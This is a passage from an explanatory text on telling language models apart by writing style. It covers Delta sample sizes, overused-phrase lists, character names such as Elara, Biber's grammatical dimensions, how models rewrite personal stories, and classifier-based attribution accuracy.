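An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. Researchers can apply the Delta formulas to character n-grams as well as to words. For example, with "_" marking a space, "but the" contains five character trigrams (runs of three), "but", "ut_", "t_t", "_th" and "the". Character n-grams include word endings, spaces and punctuation as well as common words.

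Punctuation can help identify which model wrote a text. The detecting models studied by Desai and colleagues associated GPT with curly quotation marks and with omitting the comma before the last item in a list. They associated Gemini with using both curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes. Word counts would miss these differences. However, word processors and websites often convert quotation marks automatically, so researchers should check that they are comparing the models' original characters.

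*Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a test that used both kinds of feature. Three models rewrote people's personal narratives, and the researchers tried to match each rewrite to its original by style. They matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with the 0.3% expected from guessing. Character-level features and word-based Delta both indicated that Claude and Gemini removed more of the differences between writers than GPT-5.4 did. This is evidence that each model imposes a uniform style on different people's writing. Determining whether Claude and Gemini impose the same style would require comparing their rewrites with each other.

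### How much text Delta needs

Word rates measured from short texts are unreliable. If a writer uses "but" five times per 1,000 words, a 200-word answer will contain it once on average, but many answers will contain none and others two or three. The measured rate will therefore be 0, 5, 10 or 15 per 1,000 in most answers. If occurrences are independent, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 1,000 × √(*p*/*L*), where *p* is the probability that a word is "but" and *L* is the text's length in words.

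| Length of text (words) | Expected count of "but" | Chance variation in the rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

In the example of models A and B, the rate of "but" varies among human authors with a standard deviation of 1 occurrence per 1,000 words. Chance variation falls to that level only when a sample reaches 5,000 words. The models differ by 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 words, and about 100,000 words from each would be needed to reduce the chance variation in that difference to half its size. Delta needs much less text because it combines the frequencies of many words.

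Experiments on novels give minimum lengths of a similar order. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, Eder, who had earlier recommended at least 5,000 words, tested 100 English novels by 33 authors. He removed one novel at a time, drew random samples of its words, and attributed each sample by comparing it with the other novels. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough for many novels, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*. But accuracy never levelled off for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, and Eder could not attribute Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* correctly at any length. Some novels needed longer samples when he counted fewer different words.

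There is no universal minimum sample length. Researchers who lack a test for their own kind of text can treat 5,000 words as a cautious starting point and 2,000 as sufficient only for distinctive writers. Samples of chat answers may need more words than Eder's samples because he drew words at random from whole novels, while a short answer is a continuous passage on one subject, in which some words occur in clusters.

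Eder also suggests a way to recognise unreliable results. He takes repeated samples of a text and calculates the Simpson index, which is the sum of the squared shares of samples assigned to each author. The index is 1 if all the samples are assigned to the same author and 0.25 if they are divided equally among four. For *Catriona*, the wrong answers were inconsistent, so a researcher would have reason to distrust them even without knowing the real author.

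A typical chat answer has only a few hundred words, so researchers usually have to pool answers. Fifty answers of 300 words make a sample of 15,000 words. Pooling all of a model's answers into one sample would hide the within-model distance, but a researcher can divide them into several batches, each with one answer to every request. Delta between batches from the same model then shows how much of the distance between models is due to chance.

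The human texts in the reference corpus should be as long as these batches. Short human texts differ more from one another by chance, which increases the standard deviations and reduces Delta. If the standard deviations come from whole novels and the model texts are short, chance variation inflates Delta.

### ChatGPT and Gemini on diabetes

For the Delta comparison in Scientific American, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka used pooled texts. She took a random 10% of ChatGPT's diabetes texts and measured its distance from all the ChatGPT texts and from all the Gemini texts. She then did the same with a sample of Gemini's texts.

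| Random sample | Delta from all ChatGPT texts | Delta from all Gemini texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Gemini | 1.45 | 0.84 |

Each sample is clearly closer to the texts by its own model, but the distance within each model is still about 60% of the distance between models. The distance within each model would probably be a little larger if the samples weren't also part of the collections Rudnicka compared them with.

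The counts include content words such as "glucose", which ChatGPT prefers, and "sugar", which Gemini prefers. The difference in formality is real, but these words would not help to tell them apart in essays about football. Comparing texts on many subjects would show how much of the distance between the models comes from more general habits.

The comparison also includes no human texts, so although it shows that ChatGPT and Gemini were distinguishable on this subject, they could still be more alike than two doctors who write leaflets for patients. Comparing the values with the expected human distance of 1.13 can't settle this, because Rudnicka doesn't report which texts the standard deviations come from.

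### Lists of overused phrases

Delta uses common words, so it misses rare phrases that readers recognise as typical of chatbots. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, call such repetitive language "slop" and developed methods for removing it from models' writing. To find it, they calculate how much more often a word or phrase *p* occurs in a model's output than in human text:

ρ(*p*) = *f*(model) / *f*(human)

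They build each model's list as follows:

1. The model writes stories in response to creative-writing prompts.
2. A program removes stop words and counts the remaining single words, pairs and trigrams. "Voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper".
3. The program divides each frequency by the human one. The human figures for single words come from wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies. For phrases, they come from stories on Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books.
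4. The list keeps the 120 words, 40 pairs and 40 trigrams with the highest ratios. An item must occur in answers to at least three prompts, which excludes names that the model repeats within a single story.

In the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" is 85,513 times as frequent as in human writing, "shimmered" 2,882 times and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times. Such large ratios are imprecise because the human frequency is tiny. If a phrase occurs 100 times per million words in a model's stories and once in a human corpus of ten million words, its ratio is 1,000. A second occurrence in the human corpus would halve the ratio. A phrase with a high ratio can still be rare in a model's output, though some are frequent. One Mistral model wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its answers to 96 prompts.

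Paech and colleagues made lists for 67 models and counted how many lists shared each item.

| Word | Share of lists | Trigram without stop words | Share of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flickered" | 98.5% | "voice barely whisper" | 68.7% |
| "leaned" | 82.1% | "said voice low" | 61.2% |
| "gaze" | 80.6% | "air thick scent" | 49.3% |
| "containment" | 77.6% | "took deep breath" | 44.8% |
| "whispered" | 68.7% | "smile playing lips" | 43.3% |

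"Flickered" is on 66 of the 67 lists and "voice barely whisper" is on 46. This is strong evidence that models have habits in common, but the percentages for words overstate how distinctive those habits are. Wordfreq covers English in general, and "flickered" is used mainly in fiction, so a human novelist would also use it much more often than the average writer. The figures for phrases are more convincing because their baseline is mostly stories and books.

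Prompts can also put the same words or phrases on different models' lists. "Addendum", for example, is on 74.6% of the lists. Both it and "containment" are unusual in ordinary fiction but common in stories written as secret laboratory reports. Several prompts asking for such stories would be enough to put both words on most models' lists. Paech and colleagues acknowledge that the lists would look different for business letters or medical advice.

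Each list has 120 places for words and only 40 for trigrams, so words have more chances to match. "Flicker", "flickered" and "flickering" also count as three separate words, and each is on more than 90% of the lists. The higher percentages for words than for trigrams therefore don't show that models agree more on words.

### How shared and family-specific habits coexist

Most of the lists include "flickered", but they still show which models are related. Paech and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of lists as the average difference in their items' ranks. A clustering program then joined the two closest lists into a group and kept joining the nearest lists or groups until it had built a tree. Models from the same family generally ended up on neighbouring branches.

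Suppose, for example, that every list has 200 items, of which 80 are common to all models, 60 are common to one family and 60 are unique to one model. Two models from different families share 80 items, while two from the same family share 140. The 80 universal items add the same amount to every pair's overlap, so only the other 120 affect which lists are closest and therefore the shape of the tree. In the real lists, the ranking of universal items can also help separate families, because one family may use "flickered" more than "gaze" and another may do the opposite.

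The tree also includes lists made from human authors' works. Paech and colleagues had trained one version of Gemma 3 12B to avoid its overused phrases, and its list was closer to the human authors' lists than any other tested model's. This suggests that such phrases account for much of the distance between models and people in the tree. It is weaker evidence about the models' style as a whole, because the training targeted the same kind of phrases that the tree measures.

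*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also reports that, across five kinds of text, a small set of features separates human writing from the output of many models, and a larger set depends on the model. Lexical diversity was the most informative feature for Gemini 3 Flash and the fourth most informative for GPT-5.4 mini, for which a readability score and the proportions of vowels and consonants were also important.

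### Characters called Elara and Elias

Names are easier to compare than phrases because a character normally has only one name. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four models. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they occur in preference-tuning data.

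*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, November 2026) is a larger comparison of stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects shown in pictures or named in a list. The paper's stated sample is 20 models, but several are versions of the same model with image input or extended reasoning. There are about ten underlying models, so agreement among the 20 is weaker evidence that different models write alike than agreement among 20 separate models would be.

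They measure concentration as the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If name *i* belongs to *c*ᵢ of the *N* characters, the probability is:

Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Leo and the other four all have different names, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is (12 + 2) / 90, or 16%. This is the Simpson index that Eder used, with a correction for small samples. The average across the models was 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would give. A typical model used its most common name for about a fifth of its characters.

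The table shows the favourite names of seven models in about 200 stories each.

| Model | Developer | Most common names, with number of characters | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | Elias (75), Elara (26), Elian (18) | 18.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Alibaba | Elara (74), Leo (24), Barnaby (19) | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | Tiber (68), Elara (42), Elias (20) | 9.1% |
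| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | Mira (19), Mara (9), Lina (8) | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | Léo (13), Mira (11), Mara (8) | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Leo (23), Elara (18), Elias (7) | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | Elias (30), Liora (16), Lena (14) | 3.2% |

Names show the same mix of shared and family-specific habits. Elara, Elias and Leo recur in models from different developers, while Tiber is common only in Gemma's output. Mira and Mara are among the three most common names for both OpenAI models but for none of the others in the study.

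The probability in the last column measures only repetition within a model. To compare two models, a researcher could calculate the probability that a character from one model has the same name as a character from the other. The researcher would multiply each name's share in one model by its share in the other, then add the products.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the characters' names with civil registers. Leo was the most common name both in the French stories and among French births in 2020, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of the births. Authors don't choose characters' names in proportion to births, so human stories about the same five objects would be a fairer comparison.

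Many models can also share a phrase that each uses only occasionally. Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted the first four words of sentences, and the most common way to begin a sentence in the middle of a Spanish story appeared in the output of all 20 models. Yet even the most common opening for a whole story accounted for only 2.7 to 4.4% of story openings in a typical model, depending on the language. The number of models that use a phrase, which the shares of Antislop lists measure, is therefore a poor guide to how often a reader will see it.

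Fixed lists can also miss new habits. When the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most common names, the average probability of a match on one of those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the probability of a match on a new name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma switched to Hemlock and Ministral to Veyra, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. Models from different companies also shared some replacements. Zephyr or a variant became one of the three most common names in models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

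## Comparing grammar and register

Lists of names and phrases don't capture how a writer builds sentences. "We decided to close the school" and "the decision to close the school" share most of their words, but a text full of phrases like "the decision to close" reads like an official report. Linguists compare such habits with multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988 to describe how registers differ. It counts grammatical features, groups the ones that tend to occur together and scores each text on every group. Researchers now use it to find out how chat models' grammar differs from people's, and whether different models differ in the same ways.

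### Biber's six dimensions

Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers, including contractions, past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness"). He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds features whose rates rise and fall together from text to text. Conversations, for example, tend to have many contractions, frequent uses of "I" and "you", and few nouns, while academic articles tend to have the reverse.

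Factor analysis gives each feature a loading between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the feature follows its group. On Biber's first dimension, contractions have a loading of 0.90, first-person pronouns 0.74 and nouns −0.80. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints the loadings, and the table below shows some of the main features. Biber named the dimensions after the purposes these features usually serve.

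| Dimension | High score | Low score | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "I" and "you", private verbs such as "think" | Nouns, prepositions, long words |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she", present participial clauses | None |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | Adverbs, including those of time and place |
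| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if" clauses | None |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None |
| 6 | Elaboration in real time | Integrated information | Some "that" clauses, "this" and "those" | None |

### How to calculate a dimension score

The researcher first turns each feature's rate into a z-score, as in Burrows's Delta. The text's score is the sum of the z-scores for features with positive loadings, minus the sum for features with negative loadings, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains. In this version, the loadings determine only which features count and whether to add or subtract them. Researchers conventionally leave out features with loadings between −0.35 and 0.35, according to CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package*.

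Suppose a person writes about a day at work and a chat model rewrites the account. This example uses five features of the first dimension, with invented rates per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Add or subtract | Mean | Standard deviation | Person's rate | Model's rate | Person's z-score | Model's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Add | 15 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| First-person pronouns | Add | 30 | 25 | 80 | 55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
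| Private verbs | Add | 18 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Nouns | Subtract | 180 | 40 | 140 | 200 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prepositions | Subtract | 110 | 25 | 85 | 110 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

The person's score is (1.0 + 2.0 + 1.0) − (−1.0 − 1.0), or 6. The model's score is (−0.5 + 1.0 + 0.0) − (0.5 + 0.0), or 0. The rewrite moved the story six points towards informational prose. Its score is average for the reference corpus and unusual only for a version of this story.

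Because the scores are sums, dimensions with more features produce larger numbers. The first dimension has 28 features and the sixth has four, so a text that is one standard deviation from average on every feature could score 28 on the first and 4 on the sixth. A three-point shift is therefore relatively larger on the sixth dimension than on the first. Changes in separate features can also cancel out in the sum, so it helps to look at the individual counts.

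### The grammar of GPT-4o and Llama 3

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared individual features. They took passages of about 500 words from 12,000 human texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, speech and television scripts. Six models read each passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style, and the researchers compared the result with the author's own next 500 words. Every model produced a usable continuation for 8,290 of the texts.

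| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling at the crowd, she sat down" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she won surprised everyone" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "patience and skill" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The door was closed" | About 0.5 |

One of GPT-4o's sentences about a wrestling match has two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Such clauses add information without a new subject or a full verb.

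All four tuned models in the study, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, used the first four features in the table much more often than humans did. Meta's base models were much closer to the human rates. Model size generally made little difference.

The two companies' models differed in other features. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini joined clauses with words such as "and" less often than people did, while all the Llama models did so more often. The OpenAI models also used more downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", and the Llama models used fewer. Meta's base models showed both of these Llama patterns, so tuning alone can't explain them.

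### How closely models can continue a text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied Biber's dimensions to texts by models from a wider range of developers. They gave 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English. Using different temperatures and system prompts, they produced 33 sets of results in English. The generated English texts total about 27 million tokens, according to their companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025).

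They compared each continuation with the rest of the human text. To allow for ordinary changes within a text, they also compared its two human parts. If *v* is a text's score on one dimension, their measure of a model's shift on that dimension is:

*b* = mean(*v*[human part 2] − *v*[model]) / SE(*v*[human part 2] − *v*[human part 1])

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. The formula subtracts the model's score from the human one, so a positive *b* means that the model scored lower. For one overall number, the researchers combined the dimensions as distances at right angles:

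*B* = √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *b*₆²)

A large *b* is easy to misread because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, the standard error is one-twentieth of the standard deviation, so a *b* of 20 means that the average shift equals one standard deviation, not 20, of the usual differences between two parts of a human text. The measure works well for ranking models tested on the same texts, but it doesn't directly show whether a reader would notice the shift.

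Most models moved towards informational prose on the first dimension, explicit reference on the third and non-abstract information on the fifth. The shift towards explicit reference was especially consistent. The second parts of people's texts also scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the openings, so the measure compares each model with the second part.

Milička and colleagues list explicit reference as the low end of the third dimension, while Biber's loadings put it at the high end. If Milička and colleagues inferred the direction from the sign of the scores, they could have described it backwards. Reinhart and colleagues' counts support the direction Milička and colleagues describe, because nominalisations and phrasal coordination both raise the score for explicit reference, and GPT-4o uses each about twice as often as people do. GPT-4o also uses fewer passives than people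 do, which fits the shift away from abstract prose.

Average shifts on the narrative dimension were small, which Milička and colleagues take as a sign that models imitate this aspect of style easily. The shifts could also be small because changes in individual features offset each other. In Nieth and colleagues' experiments, models generally used fewer past-tense verbs than people but more present participial clauses, and both features raise the narrative score.

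Some models stayed very close to the original style. Overall, the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, shifted from it about as much as one part of a human text differs from another. In one example, the models continued a memoir's reflection on the word "hope". Llama kept the memoir's plain, hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving". Language models therefore tend towards a common style but can write in others.

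Models from the same company usually didn't have similar patterns of shifts. The Claude models were mixed in with versions of GPT and Gemini, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had similar shifts at a temperature of 1 but very different ones at 0. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt, its shifts were closer to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own under a short prompt.

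### Base and tuned models

Two base models had the most human-like grammar, each on a different measure. Llama 3.1 had the best overall score in English, and OpenAI's older davinci-002 did very well on the third dimension, where most models shifted strongly. davinci-002 is less likely than newer base models to have been trained on chatbot text.

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 matched many texts well but failed completely on others. Its failures clustered at about −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, regardless of the original text's style. An average can hide this pattern, in which a model usually imitates its source but sometimes falls back on one fixed style.

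Tuning is a plausible cause of the difference, and Reinhart and colleagues found the same contrast with smaller Llama models. But the task favours base models, because they are pretrained to continue text. The instructions also differed, since base models received only the opening, while tuned models were also asked for at least 5,000 words in the same manner and style. Having both kinds of model write from a short description would be fairer in one way, but it would disadvantage base models, which often don't follow instructions.

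### English and Czech

Milička and colleagues repeated the experiment in Czech to see how models perform in a language that makes up much less of their training data. They analyzed Czech separately, using 137 features and eight dimensions. The models again tended to shift in the same direction as each other, on six of the eight dimensions, but the shifts were much larger than in English. Claude 3 Opus had the best overall score in Czech, at almost 40, and the worst scores in English were only slightly higher.

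The two sets of scores are not on exactly the same scale. If every dimension shifts equally, *B* is about 15% higher with eight dimensions than with six, because √8 is about 15% larger than √6. The standard errors also come from different collections of texts. The extra dimensions alone don't explain the gap, but a model that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as unlike human writers.

The Czech texts are also a poor test of what tuning does, because the base models davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable Czech. The closest substitute was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that continues text, but it had already undergone preference tuning. The comparison between base and tuned models therefore uses only the English texts.

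### Rewriting personal stories

People also ask chat models to edit what they have written. For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. Each model received every story with three separate requests:

- improve the story while preserving its meaning
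- improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone
- rewrite it

This produced 2,700 rewrites. Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style in each and compared them with the original. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average change in a marker divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The table shows seven of the markers, averaged over the three models, when the request was to improve the story.

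| Marker | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% | 1.12 |
| Commas | +67% | 1.40 |
| Lexical diversity | +53% | 1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | 1.50 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

All 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. The percentage increase for dashes is large because they were rare in the originals, but the share of stories with at least one dash also rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which keeps the meaning but makes the narrator sound calmer.

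The models differed much more in how far they changed the stories. These are the average effect sizes over all 13 markers, ignoring their signs.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

A plain request to rewrite produced about the same effect as a request to improve the text, so the word "improve" was not responsible for the shift. Asking for the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. It also reversed some changes, as GPT-5.4 and Claude now added a few contractions and shortened the sentences. Overall agreement in direction fell to 85%.

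The request to preserve the writer's voice roughly halved the changes in word length and emotional vocabulary but barely affected the loss of function words and first-person pronouns. It could even encourage models to invent material. One narrator had explained in a plain sentence why a stranger's username was worrying, and Claude's version added "Something inside me shifted."

### Does agreement on 13 markers show a common style?

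If each model moved each marker up or down at random, all three would agree on a given marker a quarter of the time. For 13 independent markers, the probability of complete agreement would be (1/4)¹³, or about one in 67 million. But the markers are not independent, because several measure vocabulary in overlapping ways. Replacing "the thing that I did" with "my decision", for example, changes the function words, word length and lexical diversity. If the 13 markers amounted to only four independent ones, the probability would be one in 256. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than 13 independent agreements would be.

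Van Nuenen also chose the markers in advance, leaving out features that were redundant, rare in short stories or hard to interpret. This prevents a researcher from picking only the features on which the models happened to agree, but it doesn't make the markers a representative sample of grammar. Reinhart and colleagues used a broader set that includes features on which GPT-4o and Llama moved in opposite directions. A similar set might reveal more disagreement among the newer models too.

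One such difference, in the number of sentences, appears outside the 13 markers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, reducing the average number per story by four or five, while Claude added nine. Average sentence length, one of the 13 markers, rose in every model. Claude could write more sentences and longer ones only if its rewrites were considerably longer than the originals. The extra length would also affect some other measures, such as the share of a text made up of its own 50 most common words, which falls as a text grows.

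Revision does not inevitably change grammar as much as chat models do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and model revisions of essays. Human revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%, while three models increased adjectives by 57 to 90% and reduced pronouns by 40 to 60%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by at least 40% and cut pronouns by at least 31%. Professional editors might change more than the people in that comparison did, and perhaps they would edit informal stories much as the models do.

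Rewriting also shows less of a model's own habits than writing something new, because an edited story keeps its events and many of its words. Informal originals give every model the same obvious things to change. In *Voice Under Revision*, contractions fell much more in transcribed speech (*d* = −1.15) than in Reddit posts (−0.53) or written recollections (−0.11). When models change texts in the same direction, the style of the originals may therefore be part of the reason.

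Nieth and colleagues tested free writing by giving seven tuned open models a description of a situation and asking for a conversation, an academic introduction, a how-to article, a story or a news report. For each of these registers, they compared 600 texts by each model with 600 human texts. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the full distribution of all 67 features and is zero only if two distributions are identical. Every model was further from the human texts than two human samples were from each other.

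Several earlier findings reappeared. The models used more nominalisations and present participial clauses than people did in every register, except in the Qwen models' stories. Their conversations were also less involved than people's. These habits can't be just a reaction to informal originals, because the models had no original to edit.

### Direction and distance

Two models can change human writing in the same direction and still differ widely from each other. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both moved each marker in the same direction, with an average effect size of 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini, so the average gap between them must be at least 0.85. On these markers, GPT-5.4's rewrites are therefore closer to the human originals than to Gemini's rewrites. The figures are approximate because each effect size uses its own standard deviation, but the difference is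 large.

Claude's average of 1.29 is much closer to Gemini's, but this doesn't show whether the two write alike. They could have changed the same markers by similar amounts or mostly changed different ones.

Nieth and colleagues measured the distances between models directly and found that models from the same family were generally close to each other, even when one had several times as many parameters. Google's Gemma models differed greatly from all the others. These results seem to conflict with Milička and colleagues' finding that models from one company don't group together. Part of the reason may be that six dimension scores lose details that 67 separate features preserve. The families in the free-writing study also consisted of closely related models, whereas Milička and colleagues combined several generations of GPT. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) examines grammatical differences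 between generations.

The spread of each model's texts matters as well as its average. In the free-writing study, models' grammar generally varied less than people's in all five registers except conversation. Rewriting also reduced the variation between stories, on 78% of 58 stylistic features for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.4.

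## Training a classifier to tell models apart

Delta and dimension scores describe how far apart two models' texts are on average. A classifier tests whether the difference is consistent enough to identify which model wrote a single text. Researchers call this attribution, and classifiers trained on chat models' answers are often right more than 95% of the time. Models can share a style and still be told apart this accurately, because a classifier can combine many slight differences.

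### Attribution as a statistical test

A researcher can test whether two models write differently by giving them the same prompts and training a classifier to guess which model wrote each answer. If both models were equally likely to produce any given text, any classifier would average 50% accuracy on new texts. Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore shows that the models write differently. With *N* models and equal numbers of texts from each, chance accuracy is 1/*N*.

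For two models, the best accuracy any classifier could reach is ½ + *TV*/2. *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the models produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. Suppose two models write identically, except that one adds "Certainly!" to the start of every tenth answer. *TV* is then 0.1, and no classifier can be right more than 55% of the time. If instead every answer contains a quotation, and one model always uses curly quotation marks while the other always uses straight ones, a classifier can be right every time, even though many readers would not notice the difference.

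Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might succeed where a weaker one failed. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, asked language models to say which of four models had written a political analysis. Without examples to learn from, Llama 3.3 70B was right about 24% of the time on a small sample, no better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time. Llama's result alone would have suggested that the four models wrote alike.

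Accuracy falls towards chance, as it should, when the texts come from almost the same source. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one Llama model had produced with different sampling methods, and accuracy was between 50 and 60%. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and then applied the learned change at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. Stronger versions were easier to distinguish from the original, but accuracy in telling neighbouring strengths apart mostly stayed close to 50%.

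### From samples to a confusion matrix

A typical attribution experiment has five steps:

1. Send every model the same prompts and collect equal numbers of answers.
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set, and keep all answers to one prompt in the same set.
3. Turn each answer into numbers, such as word frequencies or an embedding.
4. Train the classifier on the training answers. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight for each model and adds up the results, while a neural network can also learn combinations of features.
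5. Have the classifier guess the author of every test answer, and compare the guesses with the truth.

The split in step 2 prevents the classifier from recognising content. If GPT-4o compares time to a river in most of its 50 answers to one prompt, and some of those answers are in each set, a classifier can memorise that comparison without learning how GPT-4o writes in general.

Dietrich measured how much a classifier's score rises when its training and test texts respond to the same prompts. Several models analysed 55 political statements five times each. A model's analyses of the same statement shared much of their vocabulary. Their average similarity was 0.589, on a scale where 1 means identical word frequencies, compared with 0.104 for analyses of different statements. Dietrich scored the classifier with F1, which combines recall (the share of a model's texts that the classifier attributes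 correctly) and precision (the share of its guesses for that model that are right). With about 220 training texts, the average F1 was 0.941 when the training and test sets shared statements and 0.866 when they didn't. With about 880 texts, the figures were 0.996 and 0.991. Overlapping prompts therefore inflate the score most when training data is scarce.

The comparison in step 5 produces a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true author and a column for each guess. It can show weaknesses that a single percentage doesn't. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, language models named each text's developer without any training for the task. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of Anthropic's texts, but only 51% of the texts it attributed to Anthropic were Anthropic's. Many of the others were by Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, so a test limited to American models would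 have missed this problem.

### The reference result for models of 2024

The study by Sun and colleagues is the usual point of comparison. They collected 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. They built their classifier by fine-tuning LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, to predict from the first 512 tokens of an answer which model wrote it.

| Models compared | Chance level | Accuracy |
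|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 97.1% |
| Tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | 25% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four | 25% | 87.3% |
| Four sizes of tuned Qwen2.5 | 25% | 59.8% |
| Base and tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 96.8% |

With 5,000 test answers in the first row, random guessing would rarely score more than about a percentage point above or below 20%, so the five models clearly wrote differently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whose replies about polar bears looked like drafts by one writer, were the hardest pair to tell apart, but a classifier still did so 97.2% of the time.

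The four sizes of Qwen, which share a developer and much of their training, were much harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 63.1% in distinguishing the 14-billion-parameter model from the 32-billion one, and 85.5% in distinguishing it from the 72-billion one.

The classifiers also worked on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained them on the tuned models' answers to one of four prompt collections and tested them on the others. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%, so the patterns were not specific to one set of topics.

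To find out what the classifiers relied on, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the answers | Five chat models | Four tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation and markdown | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
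| Markdown only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in a paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

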